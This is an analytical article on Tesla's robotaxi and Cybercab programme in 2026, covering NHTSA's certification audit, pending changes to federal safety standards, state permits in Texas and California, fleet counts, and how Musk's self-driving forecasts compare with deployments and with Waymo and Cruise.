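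Zoox's case suggests a milder outcome, in which Tesla applies for an exemption, removes its certification labels and could then keep a limited fleet running while it waits for new rules. Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* describes Tesla as betting that its reading of the rules will hold up or that the government will change them before the disagreement matters. Tesla's Lars Moravy has said the company was open with NHTSA about the Cybercab for years and has "a great relationship" with its administrator, but NHTSA still opened the audit.

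### The rules NHTSA is changing

In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a hand- or foot-operated brake control in cars designed never to have a human driver. These cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but testers would apply the brakes in another way. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Launches Commonsense Updates to Brake Pedal Requirements for AVs* states that cars with manual controls would have to meet all the existing requirements. Those requirements could therefore apply to a car with a temporary plug-in pedal, if NHTSA decided that the car was designed for a human to drive at times.

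The public had 30 days to comment on the proposal, according to The Next Web's *Trump DOT proposes dropping the brake pedal requirement for fully autonomous vehicles*. The proposal is one of several at different stages.

| Standard | Part of Zoox's 2026 exemption | Progress of the change |
|---|---|---|
| 101, controls and displays | No | Announced |
| 102, gear shifting | No | Proposed |
| 103 and 104, windscreen defrosting and wiping | Yes | Proposed |
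| 108, lights and signals | Yes | Announced |
| 110, tyre information labels | No | Proposed |
| 111, mirrors and rear view | Yes | Announced |
| 126, electronic stability control | No | Announced |
| 135, brakes | Yes | Proposed |

None of these changes appears to be final. In September NHTSA said it expected to finish them "in the coming months". The main change already in force dates from 2022, when the agency adapted its occupant-protection rules to cars without steering wheels. Even so, Zoox needed exemptions from parts of three standards, those on interior impacts, window glass and crash protection.

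The brake rule alone would not solve Tesla's problem, because the changes on mirrors and turn signals are further from being final. A new rule also would not make Tesla's original certification correct, since Tesla certified the cars under the old one. But NHTSA would have much less reason to pursue a company over equipment the agency no longer requires.

### Texas and California

Federal rules determine whether Tesla may build and sell the car, and states decide whether it may carry paying passengers without a driver. After NHTSA granted Zoox its commercial exemption, for example, the company still had to meet requirements in Nevada and California before it could charge for rides, according to Smart Cities Dive.

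Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017 and bars its cities from regulating them. Under a law passed in 2025, a company also needs authorisation from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles to run a commercial driverless service. To get it, the company must declare that its cars can obey traffic law and reach a safe stop if the system fails, and must provide a plan for emergency services. The department can suspend or restrict the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

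California requires permission from two agencies for paid robotaxi rides. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and commercial deployment. The Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them, with separate stages for cars with and without drivers. Waymo took just over four years to go from its first commission permit to paid driverless rides. Tesla would need driverless permits from both agencies to remove the human driver from its paid rides in the state.

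Texas mostly relies on the company's declaration and can intervene if something goes wrong, while California requires a company to build up a record before it can sell driverless rides. Tesla's launch in Austin is therefore weaker evidence of outside scrutiny than a launch in San Francisco would be. But the lack of driverless Teslas in California doesn't show that the software can't handle driving there, because Tesla doesn't have the permits.

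Both states also expect driverless cars to comply with the federal standards or have an exemption. If NHTSA rejected Tesla's certification, the Cybercab's permission to operate in Texas could also be in doubt. The Model Y robotaxis would not have this problem because they have ordinary controls.

### What certification does not test

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards mostly cover a car's equipment and how well it protects people in a crash. A braking test measures how far the car travels after braking begins, but not whether the software detects a child in the road and brakes. A Cybercab could therefore pass every test and still run red lights. It could also fail because it lacks a pedal, even if it drives very safely.

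These tests would miss some faults, such as one in Zoox's software. Shortly before it received its commercial exemption, the company recalled the software over how its cars drove in heavy smoke, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA can investigate such faults and oversee recalls under its powers over safety defects, but by then the cars are on the road.

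NHTSA is working with an affiliate of SAE International on the first performance standards for automated driving, which it hopes to develop over the next three years. Until those standards exist, there is no federal driving test, so neither Tesla's certification nor Zoox's exemption shows that the software has passed one.

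## Announced dates compared with what was deployed

Tesla's paid rides in California still have human drivers because the company lacks permits, but this explains much less of the wider gap between the dates Elon Musk has given for driverless cars and what Tesla had on the road by then. Musk has made such forecasts for more than a decade. Tesla missed the early ones by years, but in 2025 and 2026 it delivered parts of several later ones, usually behind schedule and on a smaller scale than he had forecast.

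The table gives the scope of each promise as well as its deadline, because Tesla uses "unsupervised" both for a Tesla-owned car that drives itself around part of Austin and for a customer's car that can drive itself anywhere. The first is a much smaller achievement than the second.

| Made | Promise | Deadline | Scope | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | New Teslas have the hardware for full self-driving | Immediate | Every new car, with no limit on area | Not met. Cars with HW3 or older computers cannot support unsupervised driving |
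| April 2019 | Owners can send their cars out as robotaxis | 2020 | Over a million cars with nobody supervising, where regulators allow | Not met. Tesla owns all the driverless cars in the network |
| October 2024 | Unsupervised driving in Texas and California | 2025 | Model 3 and Model Y | Texas from January 2026, in Tesla's own cars. California rides still have drivers |
| October 2024 | Cybercab production | 2026 | No steering wheel or pedals, price under $30,000 | Production began in April 2026. Invited buyers can order at $29,990 plus a subscription |
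| January 2025 | Paid rides with no Tesla employee in the car | June 2025 | Tesla's own cars in Austin | Opened in June 2025 with safety monitors. First rides without them in January 2026 |
| July 2025 | Ride-hailing for half the US population | End of 2025 | Subject to approval | Not met. Driverless service covers parts of eight cities in two states |
| October 2025 | No safety drivers in large parts of Austin | End of 2025 | Tesla's own cars | Some cars from 22 January 2026, apparently the whole fleet by August |
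| October 2025 | Robotaxi service in 8 to 10 metropolitan areas | End of 2025 | Subject to approval, with Nevada, Florida and Arizona expected | Eight cities by November 2026, none in Nevada or Arizona |

### The promises of 2016 and 2019

In October 2016 Tesla announced that every car leaving its factory would have "the hardware needed for full self-driving capability". But cars built before 2019 turned out to need a new computer, HW3, which Tesla fitted free for customers who had bought its self-driving package. In January 2025 Musk told investors that Tesla would also have to replace HW3 for those customers, which he called "painful and difficult".

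In April 2019, Musk told investors he was "very confident" that Tesla would have robotaxis in 2020, though not everywhere, because some regulators would take longer. Schock (2026) recalls in *Tesla: Eigenes Auto als Robotaxi – Test ab Dezember?* that owners would be able to earn money from 2020 by letting their cars operate as robotaxis. Musk expected more than a million such cars.

In December 2026 the whole Robotaxi fleet had a little over 1,300 vehicles, according to figures Kothari took from Robotaxi Tracker, a site that combines public data with user sightings. That is about 0.13 per cent of the million Musk forecast for 2020. A million robotaxis in operation is now one of the targets in the pay package shareholders approved for him in November 2025.

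### The Austin launch

In January 2025 Musk said that Tesla would start a paid service in Austin that June with "no one in the car". The service opened on schedule, on 22 June, with 10 to 12 Model Ys, but each had a safety monitor in the front passenger seat.

The wording of later announcements made the gap between what Tesla announced and what it deployed harder to see. Teslamagz's *Tesla Q3, 2025 earnings call*, a summary of the October 2025 call, describes the Austin fleet as having run "without drivers" for more than a quarter of a million miles. The driver's seats were empty, but every car still had a safety monitor aboard.

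On the same call, Tesla forecast that its cars in "large parts of Austin" would have no safety drivers by the end of 2025. Cars without monitors first carried passengers on 22 January 2026, seven months after the service opened and three weeks after the new deadline. The whole Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors by August. If "large parts of Austin" meant most of the service, Tesla was about seven months late.

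### Expansion to other cities

Tesla forecast that it would offer ride-hailing in 8 to 10 areas by the end of 2025. It ended the year in two, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, with an employee in every car. Tesla began driverless rides in Dallas and Houston in April 2026, according to its *TSLA Q1 2026 Update* (2026).

Rides could be hard to get even after Tesla launched its service in a city. According to *方向盘踏板全不要* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr), Reuters journalists tried repeatedly in May to book rides in Dallas and Houston and completed only three trips. None could take them directly to the city centre, and they had to walk for about 15 minutes at the end.

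Expansion sped up from the summer. Tesla reported driverless miles in six cities in July, and Schock counted parts of eight cities in Texas and Florida in November. Tesla had forecast roughly that number for the end of 2025, so it reached it about ten and a half months late. The comparison slightly favours Tesla, since two neighbouring cities can belong to one metropolitan area.

Tesla is also expanding its service areas within those cities. In early December, it extended its Austin service to the northern suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. In Miami, the zone grew to about 59 square miles in mid-November and to about 125 on 7 December, when it first included Miami Beach, across the bay, according to Red Sidewalks' *Tesla says its driverless robotaxis now reach Miami Beach* (2026).

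Tesla is still far from serving half the US population, the share forecast in July 2025. Even if it served everyone in Texas, Florida and California, including with its supervised rides in California, it would reach about 94 million people, or 28 per cent of the country.

### Counting the cars

Tesla rarely publishes the size of its fleet, and the available figures measure different things. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla had "well over 500" robotaxis in Austin and the Bay Area combined. All the Bay Area cars had drivers and most of the Austin cars still had monitors, so the figure gave little idea of how many were driverless.

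In early September, the Texas register of automated vehicles listed 420 Tesla robotaxis (375 Model Ys and 45 Cybercabs), according to 爱范儿. By late November it listed 1,107 Cybercabs, as Hale (2026) reports in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*. Tesla maintains its own list, and it added 285 cars on 26 November. About a quarter of the Cybercabs had therefore been registered for only a few days, and few of those could have carried many passengers yet.

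| Figure | Date in 2026 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 420 | Early September | Tesla robotaxis registered in Texas, including 45 Cybercabs |
| 1,107 | Late November | Cybercabs registered in Texas |
| 518 | Late November | Cybercabs that riders have logged |
| Over 1,300 | 2 December | Robotaxi Tracker's estimate of the whole fleet |
| Over 1,000 | 3 December | Cybercabs that Tesla says are in Texas |

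The 518 cars that riders have logged are a better guide to how many Cybercabs have been in use, but riders will have missed some, and others may since have gone out of service. Mileage provides a rough check. At about 230,000 miles a day in total, the estimated fleet of 1,300 cars would average 177 miles per car, which is plausible for a taxi. If only half the cars were working, each would have to cover more than 350 miles a day, mostly on city streets, so most of the fleet is probably in regular use.

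Tesla has not said how many Cybercabs it has built. Its Texas factory has the capacity to make more than 125,000 a year, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”* (腾讯科技 [Tencent Technology], 2026). At that rate, it could build as many Cybercabs as are on the Texas register in a little over three days.

Tesla's quarterly figures put a rough upper limit on Cybercab production. The company made 464,391 vehicles from July to September, of which 457,387 were Model 3s and Model Ys. The other 7,004 included Cybertrucks and any Cybercabs that Tesla counted. Even if all 7,004 had been Cybercabs, the factory would have been running at less than a quarter of its stated capacity.

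### Building and selling the Cybercab

Tesla met its main deadline for the Cybercab. When Musk presented the car in October 2024, he conceded that he tends to be optimistic about timing and promised production "before 2027". Production began in April 2026, eight months before that deadline. The car started carrying the public in Austin on 3 September and in Dallas on 19 November, according to *Tesla Cybercab* (Schock, 2026). Tesla has announced that service will start in Miami, the first city outside Texas, on 10 December. Las Vegas and Arizona are next, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

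Tesla said at the 2024 presentation that the Cybercab would charge only wirelessly, but the production car also has a charging port. At the same event, Musk forecast running costs of $0.20 a mile. By September, Tesla had published no figure that would let outsiders check this.

Tesla opened Cybercab orders to invited customers in November at $29,990, which is $10 below the promised maximum. *Tesla Cybercab goes on sale for $29,990, slated for December deliveries* (Klender, 2026) lists a non-refundable $1,000 deposit and a compulsory "Autonomy Subscription" of $299 a month, with the first month included in the price. Over five years, the subscription would add $17,641, for a total of $47,631 before insurance and electricity. The fee may change, because Musk considers it too high, according to *Tesla makes major Cybercab announcement as driverless vehicle goes on sale* (Sinkewicz, 2026).

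Buyers can use the car only within certain areas. Landymore (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Is Rushing a Tesla Business Move* that Tesla's terms also limit the car to private use, so owners could not yet earn fares with it. Musk had promised in 2024 that owners would be able to add their cars to the fleet and earn money.

Musk also has a personal reason to deliver a few cars quickly. Landymore recounts that in 2024 the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee promised to shave his head if any customer could buy a Cybercab for $30,000 or less by the end of 2026. At the shareholder meeting on 3 December 2026, Musk mentioned the bet and added, "I do hate losing bets". He said the software that owners would need to free a stuck car should be ready in "a week or two".

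Tesla could meet the deadline with a handful of deliveries without showing that it can support private owners. In *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, Ehsan (2026) reports that Musk admitted Tesla was "a little bit slow on selling Cybercab" because the car has no controls. Musk expects Tesla to keep "the vast majority" of the fleet and hopes to sell more in 2027. Those plans also depend on NHTSA's audit of the car's certification.

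### Customers' cars in the Robotaxi network

The 2019 promise matters most to existing owners. On Tesla's October 2026 earnings call, Ashok Elluswamy said that version 15 of FSD would bring the robotaxis' software to customers' cars, and that unsupervised driving would begin "somewhere around Q2 next year", according to Lambert. Dow noted that this differed from the usual answer of the past decade, which was the end of the following year.

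Less than a month later, Musk gave an earlier date. When an Uber driver in Austin wrote on X that he would happily leave the work to his Model Y, Musk replied on 16 November, "Coming soon. If things go well, may start trials next month." The two dates would be compatible if Tesla tried the idea with a few owners in December and opened it to others in the spring, but Tesla had not explained how they fit together. At the December meeting, Musk described the network without giving a start date.

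Musk described something between Uber and Airbnb. Owners would choose when their cars joined or left the fleet and which passengers they served, according to the Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *特斯拉股东会实录* (2026). Tesla has not yet said how it would share the fares or who would insure the cars. Musk told a shareholder that "the taxi life is a hard life", and investor Gary Black expects fewer than half of owners to take part, because many would not want strangers in their cars.

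At the same meeting Musk said he was 99 per cent confident that unsupervised driving would work "everywhere on Earth next year", though governments might hold it back. This forecast is about what the software will be able to do, so it will be difficult to check. If Tesla's cars were still driving unsupervised in only a few American states at the end of 2027, Musk could blame regulators. The date for customers' cars is a much better test, because anyone can see whether an ordinary owner in Texas is able to use the service.

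### Owners with older computers

In January 2025, Musk promised to replace the HW3 computer for owners who had bought Full Self-Driving outright, at prices that once reached $15,000. The promise left out many owners of the roughly 4 million HW3 cars, who had never bought the software or subscribed monthly. Those who paid in advance have the strongest claim, because Tesla sold them a future capability that their cars' computers cannot provide.

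Owners of HW3 vehicles still don't know when or how Tesla will provide an upgrade. On its October call, Tesla skipped a shareholder's question about when owners would learn whether they could have a free one. The question began with the statement that the company "has acknowledged that HW3 vehicles cannot support unsupervised FSD". It ranked fifth among the questions shareholders had submitted, and Tesla answered several that ranked lower.

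In December a Cybertruck owner asked Musk about upgrades from AI4, the newer computer. According to 财联社, Musk discussed possible ways to upgrade to later chips but gave no price or timetable. He also said that the software now running on AI4 was about ten times as efficient as in early 2025 and could still improve. If he is right, AI4 owners may not need an upgrade.

Replacing the older computers would be a large job even after Tesla decided to do it. If a million owners qualified and Tesla's workshops could convert 10,000 cars a week, the work would take almost two years. At that rate, some owners would still be waiting in 2029 if the work began when Tesla hopes to introduce unsupervised driving in customers' cars.

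### How late the promises were

Tesla's promise that customers' cars would work as robotaxis will be at least six and a half years late even if the company keeps to its current date, while its more recent promises about its own fleet have slipped by months. Its first Austin rides without a monitor came seven months later than promised, and it reached eight cities almost eleven months late. If customers' cars slip by similar amounts from the end of June 2027, they will start driving unsupervised between about January and May 2028. This is a rough guide based on very few cases. Tesla is also in a better position than in 2019, because closely related software already drives its robotaxis.

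Tesla has also made the task easier by narrowing it. In 2019 Musk talked about a million cars owned by customers. The service that opened in 2025 used about a dozen of Tesla's own cars in part of one city, with an employee in each. The plan for 2027 includes customers' cars again, but only inside the Robotaxi zones, and probably without HW3 cars at first.

### The case for Tesla

Tesla's defenders can point out that the company eventually did several things many people doubted it would ever do. It runs cars without supervisors, and it put a car without a steering wheel into production in the year it had promised. Jewiss described the Cybercab as joining the Austin fleet on schedule. Musk's forecast for version 15 of FSD was also accurate. He said in spring 2026 that it would arrive "hopefully by the end of this year, but certainly by early next year", according to a transcript on Equibles.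 At the December meeting Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, said the company had recently begun releasing it.

Several forecasts were conditional. Tesla said its plans for 8 to 10 areas depended on regulators, and California's permits take years to obtain. Regulation does not explain the delays in Austin, because Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017.

Caution better explains the delay there. Tesla said in October 2025 that it wanted to avoid accidents, and keeping the monitors for seven more months was safer than removing them to meet a deadline. The delay therefore reflects well on how Tesla ran the service, even though it makes Musk's dates less reliable. People who bought a car or shares because of those dates still had reason to feel misled.

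### Forecasts by Waymo and Cruise

Other companies have also missed their dates for driverless cars by a wide margin. In 2018 Waymo planned to open a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area by the end of the year. The service launched that December with an operator behind the wheel, much as Tesla's later launched with monitors. Waymo did not open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020, 22 months after the launch. Tesla took less time to go from a supervised launch to driverless public rides, although it started years later and with a very small fleet.

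Waymo's forecast of its size was less accurate. In March 2018 it announced a deal for up to 20,000 Jaguar I-Pace cars, which Jaguar would build in the model's first two years of production. Waymo said the cars could provide a million trips a day. In spring 2026 its cars drove about 560,000 miles a day, enough for a million trips only if they averaged about half a mile.

Waymo's more recent dates have been more accurate. In December 2024 it announced that it would open in Miami in 2026, and it opened there in January 2026. In September 2026 it had driverless services in 14 cities and 988 cars registered in Texas, more than twice as many as Tesla, according to 爱范儿.

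Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, did worse than either. In late 2017 GM told investors that it would run robotaxis on a large scale in big cities in 2019. Soon afterwards it unveiled a car for the service that had no steering wheel or pedals, but that car never carried paying passengers. Cruise first charged for driverless rides in 2022. California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

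Tesla's lateness is therefore not unusual for the industry, and the company has outlasted one competitor that made similar promises. Unlike Tesla, however, Waymo and Cruise did not charge private car owners in advance for self-driving software. Someone who bought a Tesla with Full Self-Driving in 2019, expecting it to work as a robotaxi a year later, will by the summer of 2027 have an eight-year-old car that still needs a new computer.
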